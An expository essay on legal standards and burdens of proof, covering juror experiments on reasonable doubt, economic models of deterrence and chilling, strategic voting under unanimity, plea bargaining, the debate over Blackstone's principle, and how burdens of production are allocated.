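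When Schweizer asked the Swiss participants what degree of belief the law requires, the median answer was 91%. But from their decisions, he estimated that they were as likely to grant the claim as to refuse it when their degree of belief was only 63%. The results for 247 members of the German public who judged the same case did not differ significantly from those for the Swiss courts. Schweizer compares this with an Israeli study by Eyal Zamir and Ilana Ritov, which put the same point at an estimated 70% for trial lawyers. The Swiss participants therefore needed slightly less conviction than the Israeli lawyers, even though they were supposed to be nearly certain and Israeli civil courts use the preponderance standard, under which anything over 50% is enough.

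Some participants read a version in which the alleged borrower sued first, asking the court to declare that he owed nothing. The estimate in that version was 86%, which suggests that 63% is not a fixed Swiss standard, though the 86% has a wide margin of error because few people granted the claim. Temperament also seems to matter, since participants who were more reluctant to risk losing money in small gambles were less willing to make the friend pay.

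Schweizer also estimated the standard that the judges' own view of the errors would justify. At a seminar in Berne, 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers imagined that a donor had given them 100,000 francs to spend on preventing the possible outcomes of a similar lawsuit. Of the 47, 34 split the money equally between preventing a wrongful award and preventing a wrongful refusal. The average amounts imply a threshold of 51%. Swiss judges report a standard of about 91% but decided the lender's case at about 63%. At least in this case, their decisions were closer to the 51% threshold than to the official rule.

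### Which mistake do people mind more?

*Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023), which draws on national surveys of more than 12,000 people, finds that most Americans do not share the law's view that a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% of respondents in these surveys rated the two errors as equally bad, and that a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents rated the errors as equally bad, as did at least half of respondents for every crime in the surveys, from drunk driving to rape.

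Earlier surveys, which made people choose the worse error, seemed to show the opposite. Bastian's *Aversion to Error* reports that 75% of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, said convicting an innocent person was the worse mistake. In 2016 the figure in an international survey was 61%. Both findings can hold if many people lean slightly towards protecting the innocent but say so only when they have to choose. A slight preference is far from ten to one, and treating the two errors as equally bad would justify only the civil standard.

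Mock jurors who rated the errors equally, or who thought false acquittals were worse, were more likely to convict. This link with behaviour suggests that the 63% is meaningful, even though people often pick the middle option in a survey without thinking hard about it. In one of the experiments that Garrett and Mitchell report, 58% of those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted guilty, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions, although both groups had seen the same evidence. Because these groups are at the two ends of the scale, the gap between them overstates how much the majority in the middle differs from people who agree with Blackstone.

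A juror who worries about freeing criminals could convict more often by requiring less proof, or by finding the prosecution's evidence more convincing. Garrett and Mitchell found that such jurors are more receptive to the prosecution's evidence. Such a juror might sincerely try to apply a 91% threshold and still convict too readily, because an ordinary eyewitness is enough to make her 91% sure. Explaining the standard better would not help much, so Garrett and Mitchell want courts to rely less on instructions and instead screen out weak cases before trial or limit the evidence jurors hear.

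In a newer experiment, Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues tested whether a reminder could weaken the connection. A nationally representative sample of Americans read about a burglary trial in which the defence lawyer either made an ordinary argument or quoted Blackstone's maxim. The Wilson Center reports that the quotation did not shift jurors who were already inclined to convict. Perhaps this is because jurors expect a defence lawyer to say such things, and the quotation might have more effect in a judge's instructions. Jurors who care most about catching the guilty might also respond to a lawyer's reminder that a false conviction usually leaves the real criminal free. The researchers want the public to understand this point better.

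### Mock trials and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew their verdict would not send anyone to prison, and most of them read a short summary and decided alone. The experiments are fairly good evidence of whether an instruction changes verdicts, because random assignment means the groups differ only in the instruction they received. But real juries might not convict 23% or 33% of the time on the same evidence.

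Deliberation could make real juries more demanding than the individuals in these experiments. Simon and Mahan's jurors discussed the case in groups of six for about thirty minutes. Afterwards the share who personally favoured conviction had fallen from 51% to 32% in one half of the sample and from 38% to 19% in the other. A juror with a doubt can persuade others that it is reasonable, which may partly make up for the instructions' failings. But deliberation does not reliably make juries demanding. In a 1996 study by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, 480 adults eligible for jury service sat in six-person juries and put the prosecution's burden at only 61% on average. The researchers worried that these juries were convicting on weak evidence.

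Mock trials also usually have no correct verdict. If 29% of people convict a man on one accusation and one denial, researchers can say that this is more than 16%, but not that any of the convictions are mistakes. Stillwell (2025) proposes to solve both problems with "placebo trials", in which jurors sit through what they believe is a real trial and acquittal is the correct verdict. Any change in the instructions that led to more convictions would then be causing more errors. Courts might reasonably object to deceiving jurors, who could become suspicious of real trials. The design also has no guilty defendants, so it would show how many false convictions an instruction prevents but not how many false acquittals it causes.

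### Why courts refuse numbers

American courts still explain reasonable doubt only in words. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge used a scale from zero to ten to explain it to the jury, placing the civil standard just above five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It considered reasonable doubt inherently qualitative, and thought a number could lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors.

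The court was right about the 75% threshold, which is well below the 90% that judges usually give, but that is a reason to choose a higher number. If real jurors convict at somewhere between 60% and 80%, as some of the experiments suggest, an instruction to require 90% would help defendants, provided that jurors followed it. Experiments have so far given little support to the claim about confusion. Kagehiro and Stanton's students applied numbers better than words, and Woody and Greene's mock jurors did no worse with numbers than with words.

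Other judges object that giving jurors a number changes their task. In *United States v. Hall* (1988), Judge Richard Posner wrote that estimates of probability are useful to gamblers and scientists but unlikely to help a jury. He distinguished telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts from telling them to decide whether guilt is more than 75%, 95% or 99% probable. Most trial judges seem to agree. Over 90% of those in Simon's survey opposed having jurors estimate the probability of guilt and the court convert it into a verdict. They were confident that jurors already understood the standards as judges did, but the answers about the preponderance standard later contradicted this. Tribe objects on moral grounds that a jury should not announce an acceptable risk of convicting the innocent, and experiments on comprehension cannot resolve that objection.

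Courts have occasionally used numbers to review a verdict. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a woman in Washington, D.C., had identified a boy as one of the people who robbed her, and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the finding of guilt, partly because it read Simon and Mahan's survey as showing that judges require more certainty than that. The majority thought that very few judges, if any, would accept a probability of 80%, and that all would reject 70%. But 31% of the judges in the survey had put their own threshold at 80% or less, and 8% at 70% or less. The decision still seems right, since it is hard to see how the trial judge could have been much surer than the only witness. But the survey shows that the outcome might have depended on which judge heard the case.

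Two juries could agree about the evidence and still reach different verdicts because they understand reasonable doubt differently. Harry Saunders has argued that this is unfair enough to be unconstitutional. Stating the standard as a number would give juries the same threshold, but it would not make them agree about how strong the evidence is. Garrett and Mitchell's results suggest that much of the variation between jurors comes from that disagreement.

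Research outside the law suggests combining words with numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2012 that members of the public took the phrase to mean between 65% and 75%, and that people understood such phrases most accurately when a number accompanied them.

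Courts could most easily try adding a number to the civil standard. Jurors misread that standard most, the law already defines it as more likely than not, and courts could add "more than 50%" without announcing an acceptable rate of false convictions. Even so, the number might not change some verdicts. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, tested 67 law students with a mock civil trial in which statistics made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. Adding 51% to the verbal standard did not lead them to assign liability correctly. The students may have understood the number but still refused to hold someone liable on statistics alone, as most people do in the rodeo case.

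## What happens when people adapt to a higher standard?

A new standard of proof changes who ends up in court. Juror experiments leave this effect out because they change only the instruction and keep the case the same, and calculations of error ratios leave it out because they start from a fixed 1,000 defendants. If convictions become harder to get, some people may commit crimes they would otherwise have avoided, prosecutors may bring different cases, and legislators may lengthen sentences. As a result, a stricter standard may protect innocent people less than expected, and it can even increase the number of innocent people punished.

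### Deterring and chilling

Kaplan's method weighs the two possible mistakes about the defendant in court, much as a doctor weighs whether to operate. The doctor's rule doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease. Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that courts' rules usually do influence what people do, long before a trial. A judge's habits similarly influence an AI model that learns from its verdicts.

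Kaplow, a legal economist, works out the mathematics in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012). His model has two kinds of act. A harmful act benefits the person who does it but hurts someone else. A benign act hurts nobody but can look like a harmful one. A big shop might cut its prices to drive a rival out of business, for example, or just to attract customers. Events happen in this order:

1. The government decides how closely to watch, how large the penalty will be and how strong the evidence must be.
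2. People learn which kind of act is open to them and how much they would gain from it.
3. They act if the gain is larger than the penalty they expect.
4. Officials notice some of the acts and bring the people responsible to court.
5. The court sees a signal, a single measure of how strong the evidence is, which tends to be higher for harmful acts. It imposes the penalty if the signal is above a cutoff.

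The expected penalty is the chance that officials notice the act, times the chance that the signal is above the cutoff, times the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is $100,000, officials notice one act in ten, and the signal is above the cutoff for 60% of harmful acts and 10% of benign ones. The expected penalty is then $6,000 for a harmful act and $1,000 for a benign one. A shop is deterred from ruining its rival if it would gain less than $6,000 by doing so. It also cancels any honest promotion that would gain it less than $1,000, which Kaplow calls chilling. Doctors who turn away high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits are a real example.

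A higher cutoff reduces both effects. The best cutoff is the one at which a small change would do as much harm as good:

D × (h − b) = C × v

Here D is the number of harmful acts that a slightly lower cutoff would deter, h is the harm each does to others, and b is what the person deterred would have gained. C is the number of benign acts that the lower cutoff would chill, and v is what each was worth. Only people whose gain is about equal to the expected penalty change their minds, so b is $6,000 and v is $1,000 in the example. If ruining a rival does $26,000 of harm, deterring one such act is worth $20,000. Lowering the cutoff is then worthwhile if it chills fewer than twenty promotions for each harmful act it deters.

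This condition does not include the probability that the defendant did the harmful act, so the best cutoff may be much stricter or much laxer than the civil standard. Kaplow would demand very strong evidence where the harm is small and hard to deter, and a lax rule would chill much useful activity. Weak evidence could be enough where the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and there is little useful activity to chill.

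Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently, such as whether to approve a drug or permit a merger. The agency is mainly deciding what to allow in the future, so it can weigh the benefits and harms of each outcome, as the doctor does. This is close to Kaplan's method. Kaplow notes that these agencies do not ordinarily ask only whether the product is more likely than not to be beneficial.

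### How a stricter standard can punish more innocent people

If a stricter standard makes benign acts safer, more people will do them, and more of those people may end up in court. In the example below, each risk is the chance that officials notice the act and the court then imposes the penalty.

| | Lower standard | Higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| People who do the benign act | 100 | 300 |
| Their risk of punishment | 10% | 6% |
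| People wrongly punished | 10 | 18 |
| People who do the harmful act | 40 | 50 |
| Their risk of punishment | 50% | 40% |
| People rightly punished | 20 | 20 |

The higher standard nearly doubles the number of people wrongly punished. It also makes a finding of liability less reliable, because the share of punished people who did something harmful falls from 67% to 53%. Kaplow shows that this share can also fall among cases that only just meet the new cutoff. This is a problem for any standard stated as a probability. If the standard is 50%, for example, there might be several cutoffs at which borderline cases are 50% likely to involve a harmful act, or there might be none.

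The eight additional mistakes do not show that the higher standard is worse. Another 200 people are doing something useful, and each of them runs a smaller risk of a false verdict than before. Kaplow says that a large drop in chilling is a reason to raise the cutoff. The number of false verdicts is a poor measure of a standard when that number rises because more people feel safe enough to act.

Chilling matters less for ordinary crimes, because few people avoid innocent activities for fear of a burglary conviction. But Kaplow describes another way a stricter standard could produce more mistakes. The police usually start with a crime and look for whoever did it, so if a stricter standard weakens deterrence, there will be more crimes, more investigations and more innocent suspects.

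This would increase false convictions only if crime rose a great deal. In the earlier example with 500 guilty and 500 innocent defendants, raising the threshold from 50% to 91% reduced false convictions from 79 to 8 and correct convictions from 421 to 220. The number of defendants would have to grow about tenfold to cancel the drop in false convictions, and it is hard to believe that roughly halving the chance of conviction would cause that. Raising the threshold again, to 95%, would reduce false convictions from 8 to 3, so two and a half times as many defendants would be enough to cancel the drop, which is still a very large increase.

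### Deterrence and the cost of prison

False convictions can also weaken deterrence, because the law gives people less reason to obey it if they may be punished anyway. In the model of Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, a crime pays if

gain from the crime > q × c × (chance that a guilty defendant is convicted − chance that an innocent one is),

where q is the chance of arrest and c is how bad the punishment is for the person who suffers it. One percentage point more of either error reduces the right-hand side by the same amount. The economist Ivan Png had shown in 1986 that the two errors are equally bad for deterrence. In the worked example, the difference in brackets is 68 percentage points at a threshold of 50% but only 42 at 91%, so the stricter standard removes more than a third of the deterrent effect.

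This seems to favour the standard that produces the fewest errors in total. Rizzolli and Saraceno argue for a stricter one because punishment harms prisoners and costs the public money. A standard slightly stricter than the one that minimises crime would barely change the crime rate but would immediately reduce the number of people in prison. The argument is appealing because it does not depend on the view that convicting an innocent person is morally worse than acquitting a guilty one. But it does not establish how far the standard should be raised above the one that minimises errors.

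Kaplow is more cautious, pointing out that a higher standard reduces the share of defendants whom courts punish but may increase the number of defendants, so the expense of punishment is not always a reason for stricter proof. The two positions are compatible, because the loss of deterrence is negligible for the first small increase in the standard and grows with further increases.

Png's result depends on the assumption that committing the crime lowers a person's risk of being falsely convicted, which is often unrealistic. Rizzolli and Saraceno assume that police are equally likely to arrest guilty and innocent people and that each person faces a single possible charge. But a burglar can still be wrongly convicted of someone else's burglary. If committing a crime doesn't change that risk, then the risk doesn't give people a reason to commit one.

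### When one vote decides

Jurors can also adapt to a strict rule. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how requiring a unanimous verdict could make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted, even though it lets a single doubtful juror prevent a conviction.

Suppose twelve jurors vote without talking to one another. Half of all defendants are guilty, and each juror forms an independent impression of the case that is right 80% of the time. The jurors all take Blackstone's ratio to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so they want to convict only if the odds of guilt are at least 10 to 1.

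One juror has the impression that the defendant is innocent. If anyone else votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does, so her vote matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty. She should therefore ask how likely he is to be guilty in that case. If the others vote according to their impressions, all eleven of those impressions point to guilt. Hers cancels one of them, and each of the remaining ten multiplies the odds of guilt by four. That makes the odds about a million to one, so she should vote guilty despite her own impression.

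But if every juror reasons like this, eleven guilty votes no longer mean eleven impressions of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no juror would want to depart from. Jurors whose impression is of guilt always vote guilty, and the others do so with some probability s. That probability must leave the odds at exactly 10 to 1 for a juror with an impression of innocence whose vote decides the case. This requires

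((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))^11 = 10 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 40.

The numerator is the chance that a juror votes guilty when the defendant is guilty, and the denominator is the same chance when the defendant is innocent. Solving for s gives about 0.57, so jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty more than half the time.

| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
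|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | By their own impressions | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 of 12 | Strategically | 0.60% | 66% |
| 7 of 12 | By their own impressions | 0.39% | 1.9% |

When jurors vote strategically, unanimity convicts innocent defendants more often than the seven-vote rule that Poisson studied in France, and it also acquits guilty ones far more often. Under the seven-vote rule, strategic jurors would follow their own impressions, because one vote decides the verdict only when the others are almost evenly split. In this model, an innocent defendant's risk of conviction under unanimity rises towards 0.73% as the jury grows.

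The result depends on jurors voting in silence and on every split vote producing an acquittal. Peter Coughlan relaxes these assumptions in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). In many courts a split jury leads to a mistrial, and the prosecution can try again. A juror's vote then also matters when the other eleven vote to acquit, which gives her a reason to vote honestly if she thinks the defendant is innocent. Jurors who can talk may share their impressions before voting. With either change, Coughlan finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

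Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people guessed which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each person privately saw one ball from the jar, and its colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time. One jar stood for guilt, and choosing it took a majority vote in some rounds and a unanimous vote in others.

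Under unanimity, many people voted for the "guilty" jar after seeing a ball that pointed to the other one. The theory predicted that 31% would do so in groups of three and 65% in groups of six, and the observed rates were about 36% and 48%. Yet groups wrongly chose the "guilty" jar less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Even a modest departure from the theory makes a large difference to this error. If people in a group of six vote against a ball that points to the other jar 65% of the time, the group wrongly "convicts" 19% of the time. If they do so 48% of the time, it wrongly convicts about 7% of the time.

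When the groups held a practice vote first, most people used it to reveal what they had seen, and the final votes largely followed the shared evidence. Real jurors deliberate for hours, so they are more like these groups than like the jurors in the original model, who vote without talking. The experiment shows that people do vote strategically, but it is poor evidence that unanimity endangers innocent defendants.

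### Bargaining around the standard

Most American felony convictions follow a guilty plea, so no fact-finder decides whether there is a reasonable doubt. A judge who accepts a plea must check that it is voluntary and has some basis in fact, which is a far weaker requirement. In *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970), a man facing a possible death sentence for murder pleaded guilty to a lesser charge while insisting he was innocent. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the plea, given the strong evidence against him.

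The standard still affects plea bargains. Suppose an innocent defendant faces ten years in prison and has a 20% chance of conviction at trial. If he cares only about expected prison time, he should accept any offer below two years. If a stricter standard halves the chance of conviction, he should accept only offers below one year. Kaplow uses this idea to leave plea bargaining out of his main analysis, assuming that a plea carries the same punishment, on average, as a trial would.

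That simplification leaves out the conviction itself. The defendant who pleads guilty in return for eleven months has a criminal record, whereas at trial he would have had a 90% chance of acquittal. The stricter standard shortened his sentence but did not prevent his false conviction.

Prosecutors can also offset a stricter standard by threatening a longer sentence. If the chance of conviction falls from 20% to 10%, raising the threatened sentence from ten years to twenty keeps the expected punishment at two years. The Supreme Court allowed such a threat in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). A Kentucky prosecutor had offered to recommend five years for a man accused of passing a forged cheque for $88.30. He warned that if the man refused, he would seek a new charge carrying a mandatory life sentence because of earlier convictions. The man refused, lost at trial and received the life sentence.

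Acquittal rates are weak evidence of the standard that juries apply, because prosecutors choose which cases to try. According to Kozinski (2015), a federal appeals judge, 228 of the 3,424 federal criminal cases that went to trial in 2013 ended in acquittal, or 6.7%. The rate could be that low because jurors convict too readily, or because prosecutors take only their strongest cases to demanding jurors. If the standard rose, prosecutors could drop more of their weaker cases or settle them by plea bargain, and the acquittal rate might hardly change.

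Guilty pleas also make errors harder to count. Zalman and Norris criticise published estimates of wrongful convictions for ignoring guilty pleas by innocent defendants or making unsupported assumptions about them. Without better figures, nobody can say how much of the protection that the reasonable-doubt standard gives at trial remains when defendants plea bargain.

### Does Blackstone's principle help the innocent?

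The law professor Daniel Epps uses this kind of reasoning against Blackstone's principle in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*. He argues that the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume, and might even make them worse off. He accepts that anyone judging a single case might strongly prefer to acquit, but argues that someone designing a whole system must also consider how police, legislators and voters will respond.

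If convictions are rare, a legislature can maintain deterrence by making sentences longer, and the innocent people whom courts still convict will serve those longer sentences. It may also broaden criminal laws or weaken other protections for defendants. If crime increases, police will make more arrests, which creates more opportunities for error. A conviction also does more damage to a person's reputation where the public believes courts almost never convict the innocent.

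Epps thinks the principle also makes a political failure worse. The people who suffer most from harsh criminal laws are mostly poor and have little influence over legislators. Other voters might take more interest in how the state treats defendants if they thought they could be wrongly convicted themselves. A reputation for protecting the innocent makes harsh punishment easier to ignore, because the punishment seems to affect only the guilty.

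Two replies question whether these effects come from the principle. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* (2016), argues that many of the forces Epps describes would exist in any system. A politician who can win votes by promising longer sentences, for instance, has that incentive under any standard of proof. Bronsteen and Masur, in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle* (2015), point out that longer sentences and broader laws would reduce crime, so the overall effect on crime is uncertain. They add that the principle spares some innocent people from being charged at all, which is much better than being charged and acquitted.

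Bronsteen and Masur's strongest argument is about the length of prison sentences. Prisoners adapt to prison, so the tenth year is not nearly as bad as the first. But former prisoners have trouble finding work and rebuilding relationships, and many have serious chronic illnesses. These problems are almost as severe after one year in prison as after ten.

Suppose that, of every 100 innocent defendants, a system without the principle sends 20 to prison for ten years each, and a system with it sends 15 to prison for thirteen years and four months each. Both impose 200 years of imprisonment in total, but in the second, five more people avoid prison and its lasting effects. If Bronsteen and Masur are right about those effects, the second system is clearly better for the innocent. The same evidence makes plea bargaining look worse, because a short sentence does not spare an innocent person most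 of the harm.

Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, replies that Bronsteen and Masur measured the effects of prison in a society that already believes in the principle, and that employers and families might treat former prisoners better if they knew that courts often made mistakes. Bronsteen and Masur anticipated this reply and doubt that better treatment would help much, since the habits that help people survive in prison also make ordinary life harder. They also note that if the principle makes convictions more shameful, the shame should deter some crime, an effect Epps leaves out of his calculation.

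Epps objects that Johnson ignores the possibility that more crime means more false convictions in total. Bronsteen and Masur concede that their evidence about prison would not answer this objection, but they doubt that crime would rise. The worked example suggests that crime would probably have to rise enormously to increase the total number of false convictions, because stricter proof reduces false convictions much faster than correct ones.

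The law professor Laura Appleman makes the more fundamental objection that criminal cases set the state against an individual, who may lose liberty or even life. Epps answers that a state can choose between punishing a few people harshly and punishing more people leniently. He also cites Kaplow's observation that high stakes make false acquittals worse too, and that multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that higher stakes raise both costs by the same factor. A longer sentence makes a false conviction worse, but the harm done by a false acquittal depends partly on what the acquitted person does next.

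Epps now concedes that he did not show that the principle harms innocent defendants on balance, and he says that where his article seemed to claim this, the mistake was one of "tone and framing". He does not propose abandoning the principle, partly because the burden of proof usually falls on the person who wants to change the status quo. He still claims that comparing the harm done by two individual errors cannot justify a rule for a whole system. He is right, but the effects he describes are too uncertain to justify a lower standard.

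### Two risks to an innocent person

In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone the courts falsely acquitted. The comparison is appealing because it counts the harm that each kind of error does to innocent people.

He also estimates roughly 93,000 false acquittals and 11,000 false convictions a year. If each falsely acquitted person commits seven more violent crimes, that makes about 650,000 crimes, or 59 for each false conviction. In a country of about 304 million people, that would be one false conviction for every 28,000 people and one violent crime by a falsely acquitted person for every 470.

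These totals exaggerate what a lower standard of proof could achieve, because they include charges that prosecutors or judges dropped before trial. Counting only acquittals at trial, there would be one such crime for every 3,900 people. A lower standard would also prevent only some of those acquittals, and it would add false convictions. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 91% to 50% prevents 201 false acquittals and adds 71 false convictions. If each false acquittal leads to seven crimes, that is about 20 crimes prevented for each additional false conviction, or fewer if the real offenders stay free and commit more. On Laudan's figures this could still justify a lower standard, but the case is much weaker than it would be at 59 to 1.

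The two risks also fall on different people. Appleman emphasises that criminal justice burdens people who are poor, mentally ill or badly educated the most. Someone the police have no reason to suspect gains safety from a lower standard at almost no risk, while someone they often suspect may lose far more than the average. Johnson argues that Blackstone's principle benefits innocent defendants because it promotes equality, which Laudan's comparison of average risks leaves out.

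Laudan has proposed lowering the standard to clear and convincing evidence for defendants with earlier felony convictions, which would explicitly set different standards for different people. In *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, the law professor Paul Cassell (2018) replies that the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions rule this out because they require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He also thinks Laudan has no persuasive way to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

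Cassell nevertheless suggests a way to get most of the same effect. Courts could put violent felons on long parole or supervised release, on condition that they commit no new crimes. If the police arrested one again, the state could treat the new crime as a parole violation, which it can prove to a lower standard and without a new trial. This might satisfy the Constitution, but parolees who were innocent of the new crime could go back to prison on evidence too weak to convict them at trial.

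Police and prosecutors would adapt to either proposal. If it took less evidence to imprison people with a record, arresting one of them would become the easiest way to close a difficult case, and detectives would have less reason to keep looking for other suspects. Some offenders without a record would escape as a result. Laudan assumes that police conduct would not change, so his figures do not include these additional errors.

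## Which side should have to bring the evidence?

Laudan's proposal for repeat offenders would change how strong the evidence must be, but the prosecution would still have to bring it. Which side has to bring evidence is a separate choice, and courts can split the burden between the sides even on a single issue. When a defendant claims self-defence, for example, he has the burden of production but the prosecution has the burden of persuasion, as *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) notes.

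Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that a high standard of proof does not imply that the claimant must bring the evidence. (By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production.) Suppose a driver and the claimant he injured both have a video of the accident, but the court has not seen it. Everyone expects the court to rule against the driver if nobody produces the video. If it showed careful driving, he would produce it, so if he doesn't, the court can conclude that he was careless, whether the standard is 1% or 99%.

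### The cheaper burden

In Hay and Spier's model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and presenting it costs less than losing the case. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable. The other party presents nothing, because it will win without the evidence if it is right and lose if it is wrong. The court therefore reaches the correct result whichever side has the burden, and only the expense differs. Giving the burden to the claimant is cheaper on average if

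probability that the claimant is right × claimant's cost of proving it < probability that the defendant is right × defendant's cost of proving it.

Suppose customers sue a warehouse over damaged goods, and the warehouse is right in 90% of cases. It can prove this by printing its records, which costs 5, while a customer who is right must pay an expert 100 to work out what happened. If only the side that is right brings evidence, putting the burden on the warehouse costs an average of 4.50 per case, and putting it on the customer costs 10. The warehouse should therefore bear the burden if the aim is to spend less on evidence. If the expert's fee falls to 20, the customer's average drops to 2, and the customer should bear it instead.

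| | Customer's evidence costs 100 | Customer's evidence costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost if the customer has the burden | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| Average cost if the warehouse has the burden | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 |
| Cheaper burden | On the warehouse | On the customer |

If the customer's evidence costs 20, it is still four times as expensive as the warehouse's, but she would need it in only one case out of ten. The two burdens cost the same when her evidence costs 45, nine times as much as the warehouse's, because the warehouse is right nine times as often as she is. The common view that the side with easier access to the evidence should have to produce it therefore leaves out how often each side would need to do so.

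A court could also investigate the case itself, as in a purely inquisitorial system. But it doesn't know in advance who is right, so it would have to pay for an investigation in every case. When the expert costs 100, this would improve on putting the burden on the warehouse only if each investigation cost the court less than 4.5.

Claimants bear the burden of proof on most issues, and Hay and Spier think the formula can explain this. Each side can usually demand documents from the other, which brings their costs closer together, and most people obey the law most of the time. Suppose 90% of people take proper care, and proof costs claimants 50% more than it costs defendants. The claimant should then bear the burden unless the facts the court already knows are more than six times as likely to arise when someone is careless as when they are careful.

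Some accidents pass that test easily. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window and injured a man in the street. He did not know what had gone wrong inside, but the court thought that barrels do not normally roll out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, and left the dealer to show otherwise. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Hay and Spier's example is a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient. If surgeons are careless in 10% of operations, and a careless surgeon is a hundred times as likely as a careful one to leave an instrument behind, then the odds that a surgeon who did so was careless are about 11 to 1. The patient was also unconscious at the time, so it is much harder for her than for the surgeon to find out what happened.

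The same two considerations explain many smaller rules. Courts presume that a posted letter arrived, since nearly all letters do. American taxpayers generally have to prove that the tax authority's assessment is wrong, because they have the financial records. A borrower who says he has repaid a debt has to prove it, since he can produce a receipt and the lender has no document showing that a payment never happened.

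### Claims that the burden attracts

Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), notices a problem with the usual rule that claimants bear the burden. A claimant who knows that her claim is false, and expects a trial, has no reason to sue, because she will lose wherever the burden falls. Nearly all claims that reach court should then be true, and making claimants prove them is a waste. If defendants had the burden, they would concede the true claims by staying silent, and nobody would have to spend anything on evidence.

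This argument fails if claimants are unsure whether they are right, or if they hope for a settlement. If the warehouse has the burden and a customer with a worthless claim offers to drop it for 4, the warehouse should accept, because producing its records would cost 5. A burden on defendants can therefore attract claims that nobody would otherwise bring. In the example with the expensive expert, putting the burden on the defendant saves 5.5 per case, or 550 per hundred cases. If the warehouse fought every claim, 110 more worthless claims, at 5 each, would cancel that saving.

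The burden may also affect how people behave before any dispute arises. Hay and Spier find that under their assumptions people will take proper care wherever the burden falls. But by their algebra, a burden on the defendant makes care slightly less attractive, because a careful person who has an accident must pay to prove he was careful. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes that when the dispute is about how one party behaved, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. This is a reason to leave the burden on claimants even where defendants could produce the evidence more cheaply, though a weak one where proof costs defendants almost nothing.

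### The goldsmith's silence

Courts drew conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence long before economists had a theory of it. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stone and gave back the empty setting. The boy sued but could not prove what the stone was worth. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stone, they should assume it was the finest that would fit the setting.

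A careful reasoner would infer this even with no wish to punish the goldsmith. Suppose the stone could be worth any whole number of pounds from £1 to £10, all equally likely, and the goldsmith can produce it in court at no cost. If the jury awarded the average of £5.50 when he stayed silent, he would produce any stone worth £5 or less. His silence would then mean that the stone was worth between £6 and £10, or £8 on average. But if the jury awarded £8, he would produce a stone worth £6 or £7. Silence would then mean £8 to £10, or £9 on average, and he would produce an £8 stone to avoid paying £9. By the same reasoning he would produce a £9 stone, so he stays silent only if the stone is worth £10.

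Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this argument, now called unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, applied it to decision makers who get their information from people with a stake in the result. A single interested party may be enough to bring out the truth if the decision maker is suitably sceptical and knows what the parties want and which facts matter, but even competing parties will not generally do so if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed.

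Many people are naive in this sense. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when favourable and withheld it when not. Many of those interpreting the silence were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Most jurors decide only one case and never learn whether they were right, so they may well let a silent party off too lightly. The judge in *Armory* avoided this problem by telling the jury what to infer.

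### When silence proves less

The inference depends on the goldsmith having the stone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a thief took it before anyone valued it, and the goldsmith cannot prove the theft. His silence now has an innocent explanation, which he can use to conceal a valuable stone. The same steps now lead him to produce only stones worth £6 or less, and a silent goldsmith's stone is worth about £6.40 on average. If the chance of theft is only 10%, that average is about £8.10. An award of £10 would be too high in both cases. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that, in many models, unravelling fails when a party might have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

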